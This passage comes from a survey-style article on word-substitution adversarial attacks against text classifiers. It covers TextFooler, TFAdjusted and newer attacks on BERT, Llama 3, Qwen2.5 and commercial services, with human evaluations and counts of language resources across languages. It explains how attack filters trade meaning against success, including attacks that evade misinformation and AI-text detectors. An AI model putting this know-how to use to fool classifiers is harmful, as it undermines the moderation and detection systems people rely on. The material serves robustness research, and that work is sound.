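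*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) compares its own attack with TextFooler and gives TextFooler's minimum cosine as 0.5, a looser setting than 0.7. The version in TextAttack also uses 0.5. This allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between two word vectors, while 0.7 allows up to about 46 degrees. Results published under the name TextFooler may therefore come from noticeably different candidate lists.

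TextFooler then filters candidate words by part of speech, using spaCy's tagger. TextAttack's version is also more lenient in this step, since it uses NLTK's tagger and allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the new text with the old one. TextAttack's version allows an angle of at most half a radian between the two texts' vectors, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. It compares only a window of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts.

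In both the published algorithm and TextAttack's version, the check compares each new text with one that already contains the earlier substitutions. Each swap can therefore stay within the limit while the text moves further from the original. Jin and colleagues' altered film-review sentences had an average similarity of 0.65 to the originals, far below 0.88. Part of the gap may come from short reviews that were not checked, if the original program skipped them too.

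Only for the final choice, among candidates that change the label, does TextFooler go back to the original text.

Two examples from Jin and colleagues show the effect of the sentence check. One review compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place". Without the check, the attack replaced "place" with "mise", and with the check it chose "spot". "Spot" is a reasonable synonym for "place", but Melrose Place is a television series, so either replacement loses the comparison. TextFooler has no named-entity tagger to protect the title. Another review called some computer-animated faces "very expressive". Without the check, the attack produced "very diction", although "diction" is a noun and the part-of-speech filter was still on. With the check, it produced "their computer animated face are very affective". The adjective is better, but the attack also made "faces" singular and left the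 verb plural.

### The results against BERT in 2019

BERT was new when Jin and colleagues attacked it, and most earlier attacks had only faced smaller networks. Their results on 1,000 texts from each collection were:

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
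| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler was surprisingly effective on news articles, given that PWWS had succeeded on only 37% of the AG's News articles that a word-based CNN classified correctly. Against a classifier of the same type, TextFooler cut accuracy from 91.5% to 1.5%, a success rate of 98%, and changed a slightly smaller share of the words. Topic classifiers are evidently less robust than they seemed from the PWWS results. The most likely reason for the difference is that TextFooler can try up to 50 neighbours for a word, while PWWS may find only a handful of synonyms in WordNet. However, the two classifiers were not identical, and the attacks also rank words differently.

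Jin and colleagues had native English speakers judge 100 film-review sentences altered by an attack on an LSTM. The judges' label for the altered sentence matched the original's in 92% of cases, and the average grammar rating fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. The judges also rated each altered sentence as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) in meaning to its original, and the average was 0.91. These are good scores for sentences in which the attack had replaced about one word in seven, though the paper's error analysis is less favorable.

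The TextFooler paper lists three kinds of error, with examples from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". The two words are close in meaning when evidence shows or testifies to something, but not when a person shows an object to someone. The swap passed the part-of-speech filter because both words are verbs, and the filter ignored the missing "-s". The word vectors can't separate the senses of "show" either, because the word has a single vector for all of them.

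TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to the ungrammatical "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, so a noun could get past the part-of-speech filter.

Their last example replaces "kid" with "girl", which would be harmless in sentiment classification but wrong in entailment. A sentiment classifier's label should not depend on whether a review mentions a kid or a girl. But if a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, not that a girl is. The substitution changes the correct answer, so an entailment classifier that changes its answer too has made no mistake.

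### What the sentence check contributed

Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler without the sentence encoder. The figures are again for BERT:

| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences: accuracy after attack | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Film-review sentences: words changed | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Film-review sentences: similarity to original | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Full-length film reviews: accuracy after attack | 13.6% | 11.2% |
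| Full-length film reviews: similarity to original | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Entailment (SNLI): accuracy after attack | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI): similarity to original | 0.45 | 0.44 |

For film-review sentences, removing the sentence-encoder check raised the success rate only slightly, from about 87% to 93%, so TextFooler does not need a sentence encoder to succeed. At the setting Jin and colleagues used, the check presumably rejected few candidates that could not be replaced by others.

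It is hard to tell from these numbers how much meaning the check preserved. The similarity scores come from the same encoder that does the filtering, so a filtered text will tend to score higher whether or not a person would find it closer to the original. The check made almost no difference in the entailment task, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the encoder's insensitivity to changes in short sentences. The sentences that the attack altered in SNLI averaged eight words, so a rule that skips texts under 15 words would have the same effect.

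The paper has no comparable test for the part-of-speech filter or the adjusted vectors. Only later work showed the effect of making TextFooler much stricter.

Jin and colleagues also tried to make BERT more resistant to attack by adding altered film reviews to its training data. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from the same approach.

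### What English attacks use in 2025 and 2026

Several other attacks also use counter-fitted vectors. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in 2020, seven take at least some of their candidates from these vectors. An eighth, HotFlip, uses gradients to find candidates but rejects those whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's.

Most recent attacks try to use fewer queries or to work without scores, but they get their synonyms from the same places as before. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) save queries by finding the part of a text that influences the classifier most before testing single words. On film reviews, this cut the average number of queries against a smaller version of BERT from 425 to 362, with almost no loss of success. The replacements come from WordNet,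 as in PWWS. Letting BERT propose them instead brought no significant improvement.

Old synonym lists also work against newer classifiers. Belde and colleagues used WordNet synonyms to attack Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, and succeeded on 97% to 100% of film reviews and 66% to 69% of news articles. For the news articles, they had to change roughly 30% of the words. They measured similarity with an English sentence encoder and did not have people check the results, so it is uncertain how many of those articles still make sense.

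Enhos and colleagues reduced queries the most. They ran an adapted TextFooler many times on film reviews, recorded which swaps changed the label, and put the most effective ones in a dictionary that a new attack tries first. Against BERT, the new attack used 27 queries per review, compared with 107 for TextFooler, and succeeded 99.7% of the time. One of the effective swaps replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", which reads more like a description of a film than praise.

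To build the dictionary, Enhos and colleagues had to exclude stop words and named entities and match parts of speech, so they used nearly every kind of English tool discussed so far. Five English teachers labelled an average of 95.6 out of 100 altered texts correctly, but rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called them "clunky" or "unnatural". Enhos and colleagues tested only English, and they warn that the substitutions could transfer less well to languages with rich inflection and compound words.

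Chen and colleagues run several existing label-only attacks one after another, without proposing new substitutions, so that a later attack can succeed where an earlier one failed. The final text may differ from the original in at most 10% of its words and must reach a sentence similarity of 0.9. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for the task, the sequence succeeded on 42.0% of short film reviews and 64.2% of Yelp reviews.

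One of their examples makes the seemingly strict threshold of 0.9 look almost arbitrary. A review sentence evidently began "there are now two signs", and the attacks substituted other words for "there". The quality check rejected "harshly" and "roughly" but accepted "coldly". All three produce nonsense that a part-of-speech filter should have stopped.

*SEP-Attack*, which changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, also reached commercial services. With ten queries per text, it succeeded on 75.3% of Yelp reviews against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. The table sets its resources beside those of the other recent attacks:

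| Attack | Source of candidates | Other English resources |
|---|---|---|
| Belde and colleagues | WordNet | sentence encoder, to measure similarity |
| Enhos and colleagues | an adapted TextFooler | stop words, named entities, parts of speech |
| *SEP-Attack* | a synonym set | parts of speech |
| Chen and colleagues | existing attacks | sentence similarity |

Some papers treat the source of synonyms as a detail. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes it as a "synonym generation tool" that returns a set number of candidates, such as "abhor" for "hate". *LBA* (2026) defines its task as synonym substitution with few queries and no scores, and concentrates on the search. This is reasonable in English, where several synonym sources are ready to download, but in a language without them, building one could take most of the effort.

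Defences against word substitution also depend on language-specific resources. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both aim for a mathematical guarantee that no combination of synonym swaps can change a classifier's label. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion, possible versions, so such methods calculate bounds instead of testing every version. Both papers define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a certain distance in a set of word vectors, so the guarantee covers only swaps between words that the vectors place close together. If the vectors are poor, the guarantee may leave out real synonyms and require the classifier to give the same label to two sentences that differ only in having "east" or "west".

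Attacks have continued to rely on English resources through 2026, even as their targets have changed from small networks to large language models. A masked language model, the main alternative to a synonym list, needs no lexicon, but it must be trained on a large amount of text in the language, and its suggestions still have to be filtered. BAE, an attack of this type in TextAttack, filters BERT's suggestions with a part-of-speech tagger and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

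## What the filters achieve in English

Every tool that TextFooler needs is available for English, so English results show how well its filters can work. In 2020 Morris and colleagues checked the output of TextFooler and of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, and found that many of the altered texts had lost the original meaning or gained grammatical errors. When they tightened the filters until people agreed that the meaning survived, most of the attacks failed.

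### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an altered text into four kinds and illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammar. A version full of misspellings and stray symbols violates the overlap constraint, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but it violates the non-suspicion constraint because a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with it.

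A program can check overlap in any language by counting characters, but the other three constraints require knowledge of the language. Even a perfect check on meaning would not always keep the label correct. If a classifier has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### What readers and a grammar checker found

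Morris and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers each original text beside its altered version and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten people rated each pair. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The ratings are noisy, since on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer.

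Jin and colleagues' judges had rated TextFooler much higher, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attribute such scores to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran into a related problem in the trial run for *BERT is Robust!*, when many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers had to add a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the context.

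For grammar, Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules for English. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Some of the errors were of kinds that people rarely make. These are the counts for 3,115 pairs of texts:

| Error | Example | In the originals | In the altered texts |
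|---|---|---|---|
| "a" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | "i can't compares friday" | 25 | 328 |
| wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| "they" with a singular verb | "they does" | 7 | 78 |
| no verb where the sentence needs one | "we can appreciative it anyway" | 4 | 46 |

The counts combine the genetic attack, which has no part-of-speech filter, with TextFooler, which has one. TextFooler still introduced errors more often. Its filter checks only broad classes such as noun and verb, so "compares" can replace "compare" and a plural can replace a singular.

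Readers shown a mix of original film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler correctly identified 69.2% of them as real or computer-altered, when guessing would give 50%.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches like TextFooler but has stricter filters. To find a threshold for the word vectors, they asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence, and compared the answers with the cosine between the two words' vectors. They chose a minimum cosine of 0.9, which allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees instead of 60.

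With the word threshold fixed, they generated texts at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted measures this similarity with a version of BERT trained for the purpose instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, so its threshold of 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.88. TFAdjusted also rejects any substitution that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

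The two thresholds are also specific to English. A cosine of 0.9 may mean something different in another set of vectors, so an attacker in another language would have to collect new ratings.

The stricter filters had this effect on attacks against BERT:

| Texts | Meaning rating: TextFooler | Meaning rating: TFAdjusted | Success: TextFooler | Success: TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
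| Full-length film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Ten randomly chosen film-review sentences illustrate what the stricter filters rejected. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". The classifier called the second sentence negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new wording. In the one sentence that both attacks managed to alter, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits".

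Morris and colleagues also compared the two search methods using the same filters. With TextFooler's filters, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of film-review sentences in this test, and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%. With TFAdjusted's filters, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Changing the filters thus changed the success rate by about eighty points, compared with at most four for changing the search. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues, but the improvement evidently came from looser filters. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the attacks used the same filters.

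Poor substitutions also make worse training data. Adding TextFooler's altered sentences to a classifier's training set slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack. Morris and colleagues suspect that the robustness gain Jin and colleagues reported came from training only one model of each kind, since robustness varied a lot between training runs.

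### Which filter matters most

To separate the effects of the filters, Morris and colleagues removed them from TFAdjusted one at a time and measured the success rate again:

| Constraint removed | Film-review sentences | Full-length film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| word-vector threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| sentence encoder | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
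| grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

The word-vector threshold reduces attack success far more than anything else, and it is also the filter that depends on lists of English synonyms and antonyms.

Each test removed only one constraint, so the grammar checker may have had little effect only because the word and sentence thresholds had already rejected most of what it would catch. Even without the word threshold, TFAdjusted still draws its candidates from a word's nearest neighbours in the adjusted vectors. Morris and colleagues did not test the part-of-speech filter, and they report no human ratings for the weakened versions. The table shows how many more attacks succeeded without each filter, but some of the extra substitutions may have been good ones.

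Removing the sentence encoder had a larger effect here than in Jin and colleagues' own test. TFAdjusted's stricter threshold is probably part of the reason. Another is that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one instead of the original. Hauser and colleagues measured how much difference this makes:

| TextFooler's sentence check | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
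|---|---|---|
| none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| compares with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| compares with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The encoder filters out almost nothing the way TextFooler uses it. When it compares the altered text with the original at the same threshold, it stops most attacks on news and nearly half of those on Yelp reviews.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

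Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many successful attacks preserve the meaning. They showed workers 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with some of the surrounding text, and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 13% of PWWS's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

Most altered texts contain several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every substitution was valid. If a share *q* of substitutions is valid, independently of one another, a text with *i* substitutions is valid with probability *q*ⁱ. For TextFooler this gives 24% for a text with one substitution and 1.4% for a text with three. Averaged over all successful attacks, an estimated 4% or so of TextFooler's texts are valid, and about 1% of those from BAE, an attack that takes candidates from BERT. Hauser and colleagues consider the estimate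 generous, because people are less likely to accept a sentence with many changes. But valid substitutions may cluster in certain texts, which would make the true share higher.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, got a much more favourable result for TextFooler by asking about the label. They had 378 people read reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine attacks, and say whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 85.9% of TextFooler's. The same participants also rated how well the meaning had survived:

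| Attack | Source of candidates | Original label kept | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | adjusted word vectors | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | adjusted word vectors | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | adjusted word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | adjusted word vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
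| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |

A review can evidently lose much of its meaning and still read as positive or negative. That may be good enough for testing a sentiment classifier, but it would not be for a fact-checking system, where a single detail can make a claim false.

Only the four attacks that use adjusted vectors produced texts that kept their labels about as reliably as unaltered reviews. On texts from BAE and CLARE, the readers did little better than guessing. The attacks differ in other ways too, but BAE's results suggest that a strict sentence-similarity threshold can't replace a check on the words themselves. BAE requires a similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest threshold among the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied, yet its substitutions got the lowest ratings of the four.

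### What the filters fail to detect

Chiang and Lee, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the candidates before any filtering. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles, collected 30 candidates for each, and sorted them with the help of WordNet. The averages per word were:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted GloVe vectors | BERT filling a gap |
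|---|---|---|
| synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| antonym | 0 | 0.06 |
| another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 |

The last row must include some acceptable words that WordNet does not list as synonyms, and Chiang and Lee did not have people check it. But they argue that most of these words are unrelated to the original, so the filters have many words to remove.

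They then tested how well the cosine between two word vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of words, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The cosine scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.9 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than any synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore favours inflected forms over synonyms.

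Sentence encoders were worse at recognizing opposites. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of an article with antonyms, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave almost the same similarity as when they used synonyms. Replacing the words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.8 or more. Other encoders gave similar results. In English, then, the antonym lists used to adjust the word vectors provide most of the protection against opposites.

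LanguageTool also misses many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted prefers changes of inflection, and Chiang and Lee found them often in its output, so it relies on a checker that misses most of the bad ones. Its score of zero new grammatical errors covers only errors that LanguageTool can find. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

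Some of these changes still reveal a real weakness in the classifier. TFAdjusted reversed BERT's prediction by changing "film" to "films", and no reader would change the label for that.

### Mistakes by the filter

When an altered text passes the filters and changes the classifier's label, researchers count it as a classifier error. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that the filter may have made the error instead. In one example, an entailment classifier is given the premise that two bearded men are sitting side by side and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". An attack changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the label switches from "entailment" to "contradiction". The new label is correct, but the sentence encoder still rates the two hypotheses as similar. Morris calls a text that wrongly passes the filter a second-order adversarial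 example, and one that keeps its meaning but is misclassified a first-order example.

To compare how common the two kinds are, Morris ran two attacks at many similarity thresholds. One used WordNet synonyms to try to change the classifier's label. The other replaced at least three words with WordNet antonyms and tried to keep the similarity score above the threshold. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, so Morris concludes that most reported successes may be real errors by the classifier.

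This evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison treats WordNet synonyms as safe, but Chiang and Lee found that only a fifth of PWWS's substitutions matched the sense of the original word. A program assigned the senses and will have made mistakes, but these are unlikely to account for all of the 75.4% of substitutions it put in the wrong sense. Finding three usable antonyms in one text is also harder than finding one or two damaging synonyms, so the antonym attack will fail more often regardless of the filter.

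Morris also used the two attacks to compare similarity measures. In all nine tests, the Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors in context. Morris calls BERTScore nearly ineffectual as a filter.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

BERTScore is still used as evidence that attacks preserve meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers. TextFooler changed 7.6% of the words and BERT-Attack 13.6%, and both scored above 0.98. The paper concludes from these scores that most of the changes are faithful to the original. But about nine in ten words were unchanged, so such high scores are unsurprising.

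Attacks that do well on automatic measures can do poorly when people check the output. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes one such attack. Human judges found that only 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The paper suggests that the changed meanings came from letting a masked language model propose replacements, including antonyms, and that the nonsense came largely from deleting words. The judged texts all came from one dataset, and nearly all targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the attack into more extreme changes.

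*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports better quality for 36 kinds of rewriting meant to fool detectors of AI-written text. GPT-4o gave the rewrites average ratings between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5, and three people who checked 300 pairs found at least 92% fluent and on topic. But many of these rewrites are not word substitutions, and a text can stay on topic while contradicting the original.

### How strict the filters should be

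Hauser and colleagues object that TFAdjusted's thresholds also reject many substitutions that people accept. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.85, measured against the original text, their version of TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news articles and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. The success rate of attacks that preserve meaning is therefore uncertain, but these rates are far below the 85% and 90% that TextFooler reached with its usual check.

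The right filters also depend on what the attacker wants. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF, whose readers know the text has been altered and don't care as long as they can understand it. This attacker doesn't need to avoid suspicion, while a student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question more generally whether changes must be unnoticeable, and offer a benchmark, Advbench, for judging attacks by their practical value.

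This is a good reason to drop the grammar checker or the test for suspicion in some settings, but it rarely justifies changing the meaning. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, hate speech has failed if readers no longer perceive it as hateful, whatever label the classifier gives it.

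## How many languages have these resources

The world has more than 7,000 living languages, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). Apart from short lists of basic vocabulary, no type of resource that TextFooler and PWWS use in English exists for more than about 300 of them. Fewer languages have resources that can support an attack, because many of the resources are too small or too specialized.

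### Wordnets

A wordnet is a lexicon built like the English WordNet. *Leveraging LLMs to Automatically Construct WordNets as Bilingual Resources* (Bergh, Waitelonis and Siegel, 2025) describes two ways to make one. In the merge approach, lexicographers work out the senses of each word from scratch in their own language, which generally gives better results but takes longer. In the expansion approach, they keep the English synsets and fill them with words from the new language.

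Bond (2026), in *Methods in Lexical Semantics*, recounts how the Japanese wordnet grew by expansion. It had 49,190 concepts at its first release in 2009 and 58,039 in 2022, about half as many as the English one. The English structure did not always fit Japanese, which has separate words for an older brother (*ani*) and a younger brother (*otōto*), while English has a single synset for "brother". The builders could leave both words out or put them in the same synset, but an attack that used the shared synset could then replace *ani* with *otōto*. The 2022 version can depart from the English structure, and it separates synonyms from spelling variants. For example, the six entries for "protein" were three words in different spellings.

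In January 2026, Bond counted 35 curated wordnets. Another 250 languages had at least 100 senses each, extracted automatically from Wiktionary, and 1,200 had 100 to 200 senses from Swadesh lists, which linguists use to compare basic vocabulary. A Swadesh list normally gives one word per concept, so it offers an attacker almost no synonyms.

Other counts use different criteria. *Cygnet* (2026) converts wordnet data in 47 languages to a new format. Angelov (2025), in *An Abstract Multilingual WordNet*, covers 265 languages, but only 28 have the full morphology an attacker would need to put a substitute into the right form. The number of languages with large wordnets has grown slowly. Bond and Foster (2013), in *Linking and Extending an Open Multilingual Wordnet*, already had large wordnets for over 26.

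The Open Multilingual Wordnet, a collection of free wordnets, gives the size of each and the number of core concepts it covers, out of a list of about 5,000 common ones. These are some of its figures from 2025:

| Wordnet | Synsets | Words | Core concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 117,659 | 156,584 | 4,960 |
| Japanese | 58,597 | 90,411 | 4,960 |
| Indonesian | 37,111 | 37,934 | 4,568 |
| Arabic | 9,916 | 18,003 | 2,354 |
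| Bulgarian | 4,959 | 6,737 | 4,920 |
| Albanian | 4,675 | 6,489 | 1,528 |
| Abui (Indonesia) | 1,475 | 1,476 | 455 |

Wordnets of similar size can differ widely in how many core concepts they cover. The Bulgarian and Albanian wordnets are about equally large, but the Bulgarian one has nearly all the core concepts and the Albanian one has less than a third. PWWS would often have to skip everyday words in Albanian. The Arabic wordnet also lacks more than half the core concepts, but it lists 3.8 words per synset on average, compared with 1.8 in English, so an attacker would have plenty of candidates for the words it contains.

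### Synonym and antonym pairs

Counter-fitting the English vectors took about 45,000 synonym and antonym pairs, and no one seems to have counted the languages that have lists this large. An attacker could extract synonym pairs from a wordnet, but pairs from the Albanian wordnet would cover at most 6,489 words, while the English vectors covered 76,427.

Antonyms are harder to get because the Open Multilingual Wordnet's first shared format recorded which words belonged to which synset, but not which words were opposites. An attacker could borrow the opposites from English by treating every word in a "hot" synset as an antonym of every word in a "cold" one. In Japanese this would produce some odd pairs, because the language has different words for cold weather and for things cold to the touch. These pairs would do little harm, since the antonym list only has to push such words apart. Errors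 in the synonym list are more serious because they pull unrelated words together.

BabelNet, a much larger multilingual lexicon, automatically links WordNet to Wikipedia and other sources. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) tried using it to add synonyms to a set of translations, but found the results too broad even after filtering by BabelNet's own quality labels. For "acid", BabelNet supplied many street names for LSD. The paper adds that such errors are hard to filter automatically, especially for languages such as Welsh and Swahili, whose tools are typically worse.

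### Taggers for grammar and names

A part-of-speech tagger learns from sentences in which people have labelled every word. The main source of such sentences is Universal Dependencies, a project with over 600 contributors. It publishes treebanks, which are collections of sentences labelled with each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. According to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*, the project covered 10 languages in January 2015 and 186 in November 2025. The May 2026 release contains 2.34 million sentences (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

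The treebanks average roughly 12,000 sentences per language, but some are tiny. One for Swiss German dialects has 100 sentences, and one for Albanian has 202, all from fiction. The Chechen treebank has 3,160 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 121,443 in the Basque one. The 186 languages also include some that nobody speaks any more, such as Akkadian, whose treebanks consist of royal inscriptions.

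Even when a language has a treebank, someone still has to train a tagger on it. LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, a Czech repository of language data, offers ready-made taggers trained on the project's November 2019 release, but they cover only 61 of the 90 languages in that release. The number of ready-made taggers has probably grown since then, but in 2025 Lent still found one for only 45 of 70 languages.

The kind of text in a treebank also matters. The Afrikaans treebank consists of government documents, the Belarusian one of news, and the Coptic ones largely of scripture, sermons and saints' lives. A tagger trained on government documents will probably make more mistakes on slang and misspellings, which are common in the posts that hate-speech classifiers process. If the tagger labels a noun as a verb, TextFooler's filter may reject a good substitute and accept a bad one.

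Named-entity taggers need labelled text too, but a program can label some of it. WikiANN, a dataset from 2017, takes its labels from the links between Wikipedia articles and covers 282 languages. Automatic labelling makes this coverage possible but introduces errors, and names in an encyclopedia may differ from those in film reviews or chat messages.

### Vectors, sentence encoders and grammar checkers

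Training plain word vectors requires raw text but no annotators. Lent reported in 2025 that the fastText project offers them for 157 languages. These vectors lack the adjustment that separates synonyms from opposites.

Multilingual sentence encoders learn largely from translated sentences, which are scarcer than raw text. LaBSE, which Google researchers released in 2020, covers 109 languages. Lent reported that most of the 70 languages in the 2025 study had no sentence encoder, though LaBSE may well cover some of them. An encoder can support a language even if its training data contained very little text in that language, but its similarity scores may then not separate good substitutions from bad ones.

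Rule-based grammar checkers depend the most on expert labour, since someone who knows the language has to write a rule for each kind of error. LanguageTool supports roughly 30 languages but has far fewer rules for some of them than for English. Lent notes that most low-resource languages have no spelling or grammar checker.

### The counts side by side

The last column gives each count as a share of 7,000 languages:

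| Resource | Languages | Date of count | Made from | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated wordnet | 35 | January 2026 | expert work | 0.5% |
| Senses extracted from Wiktionary | 250 | January 2026 | volunteers' dictionary entries | 3.6% |
| Senses from Swadesh lists | 1,200 | January 2026 | short vocabulary lists | 17% |
| Synonym and antonym lists on the English scale | no general count | – | lexicons, translated text | – |
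| Treebank | 186 | November 2025 | hand-labelled sentences | 2.7% |
| Ready tagger from LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ | 61 | data of November 2019 | treebanks | 0.9% |
| Named-entity data (WikiANN) | 282 | 2017 | Wikipedia links | 4.0% |
| Plain word vectors (fastText) | 157 | 2025 | raw text | 2.2% |
| Sentence encoder (LaBSE) | 109 | 2020 | raw and translated text | 1.6% |
| Grammar checker (LanguageTool) | roughly 30 | 2025 | hand-written rules | 0.4% |

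More languages have a treebank than have fastText vectors, even though only the treebank needs annotators. This is because a hundred sentences are enough for a treebank, while useful vectors require a lot of text. Bokota, a language with about 500 speakers in Panama, has a treebank but will probably never have enough digital text for good vectors.

Counting only resources large enough to use, 157 languages have word vectors, 61 have a ready tagger in that collection, and 35 have a curated wordnet. For many languages, then, an attacker can find words that occur in similar contexts but cannot check whether they are synonyms or fit the grammar.

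### Borrowing from English

Researchers have copied labels from English to other languages since at least 2001. The method, called projection, starts with labelled English sentences and their translations. A program matches each English word to its counterpart in the translation and copies the label across. The labels can be parts of speech, types of name or word senses.

Basil, Girigowda and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Concept Lexicalizations via Dictionary-Based Cross-Lingual Sense Projection*, use projection to build wordnets. They machine-translate a collection of English texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. If "hate" is aligned with "odio" in the Spanish translation, their program, ExpandNet, adds "odio" to the synset for that sense of "hate" only if a bilingual dictionary lists the pair.

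They compared ExpandNet with two simpler methods. One accepts every dictionary translation of a word regardless of its sense, and the other has GPT-5 supply a word for each definition. Precision is the share of proposed words that BabelNet lists in the same synset:

| | French | Spanish | Chinese | Urdu |
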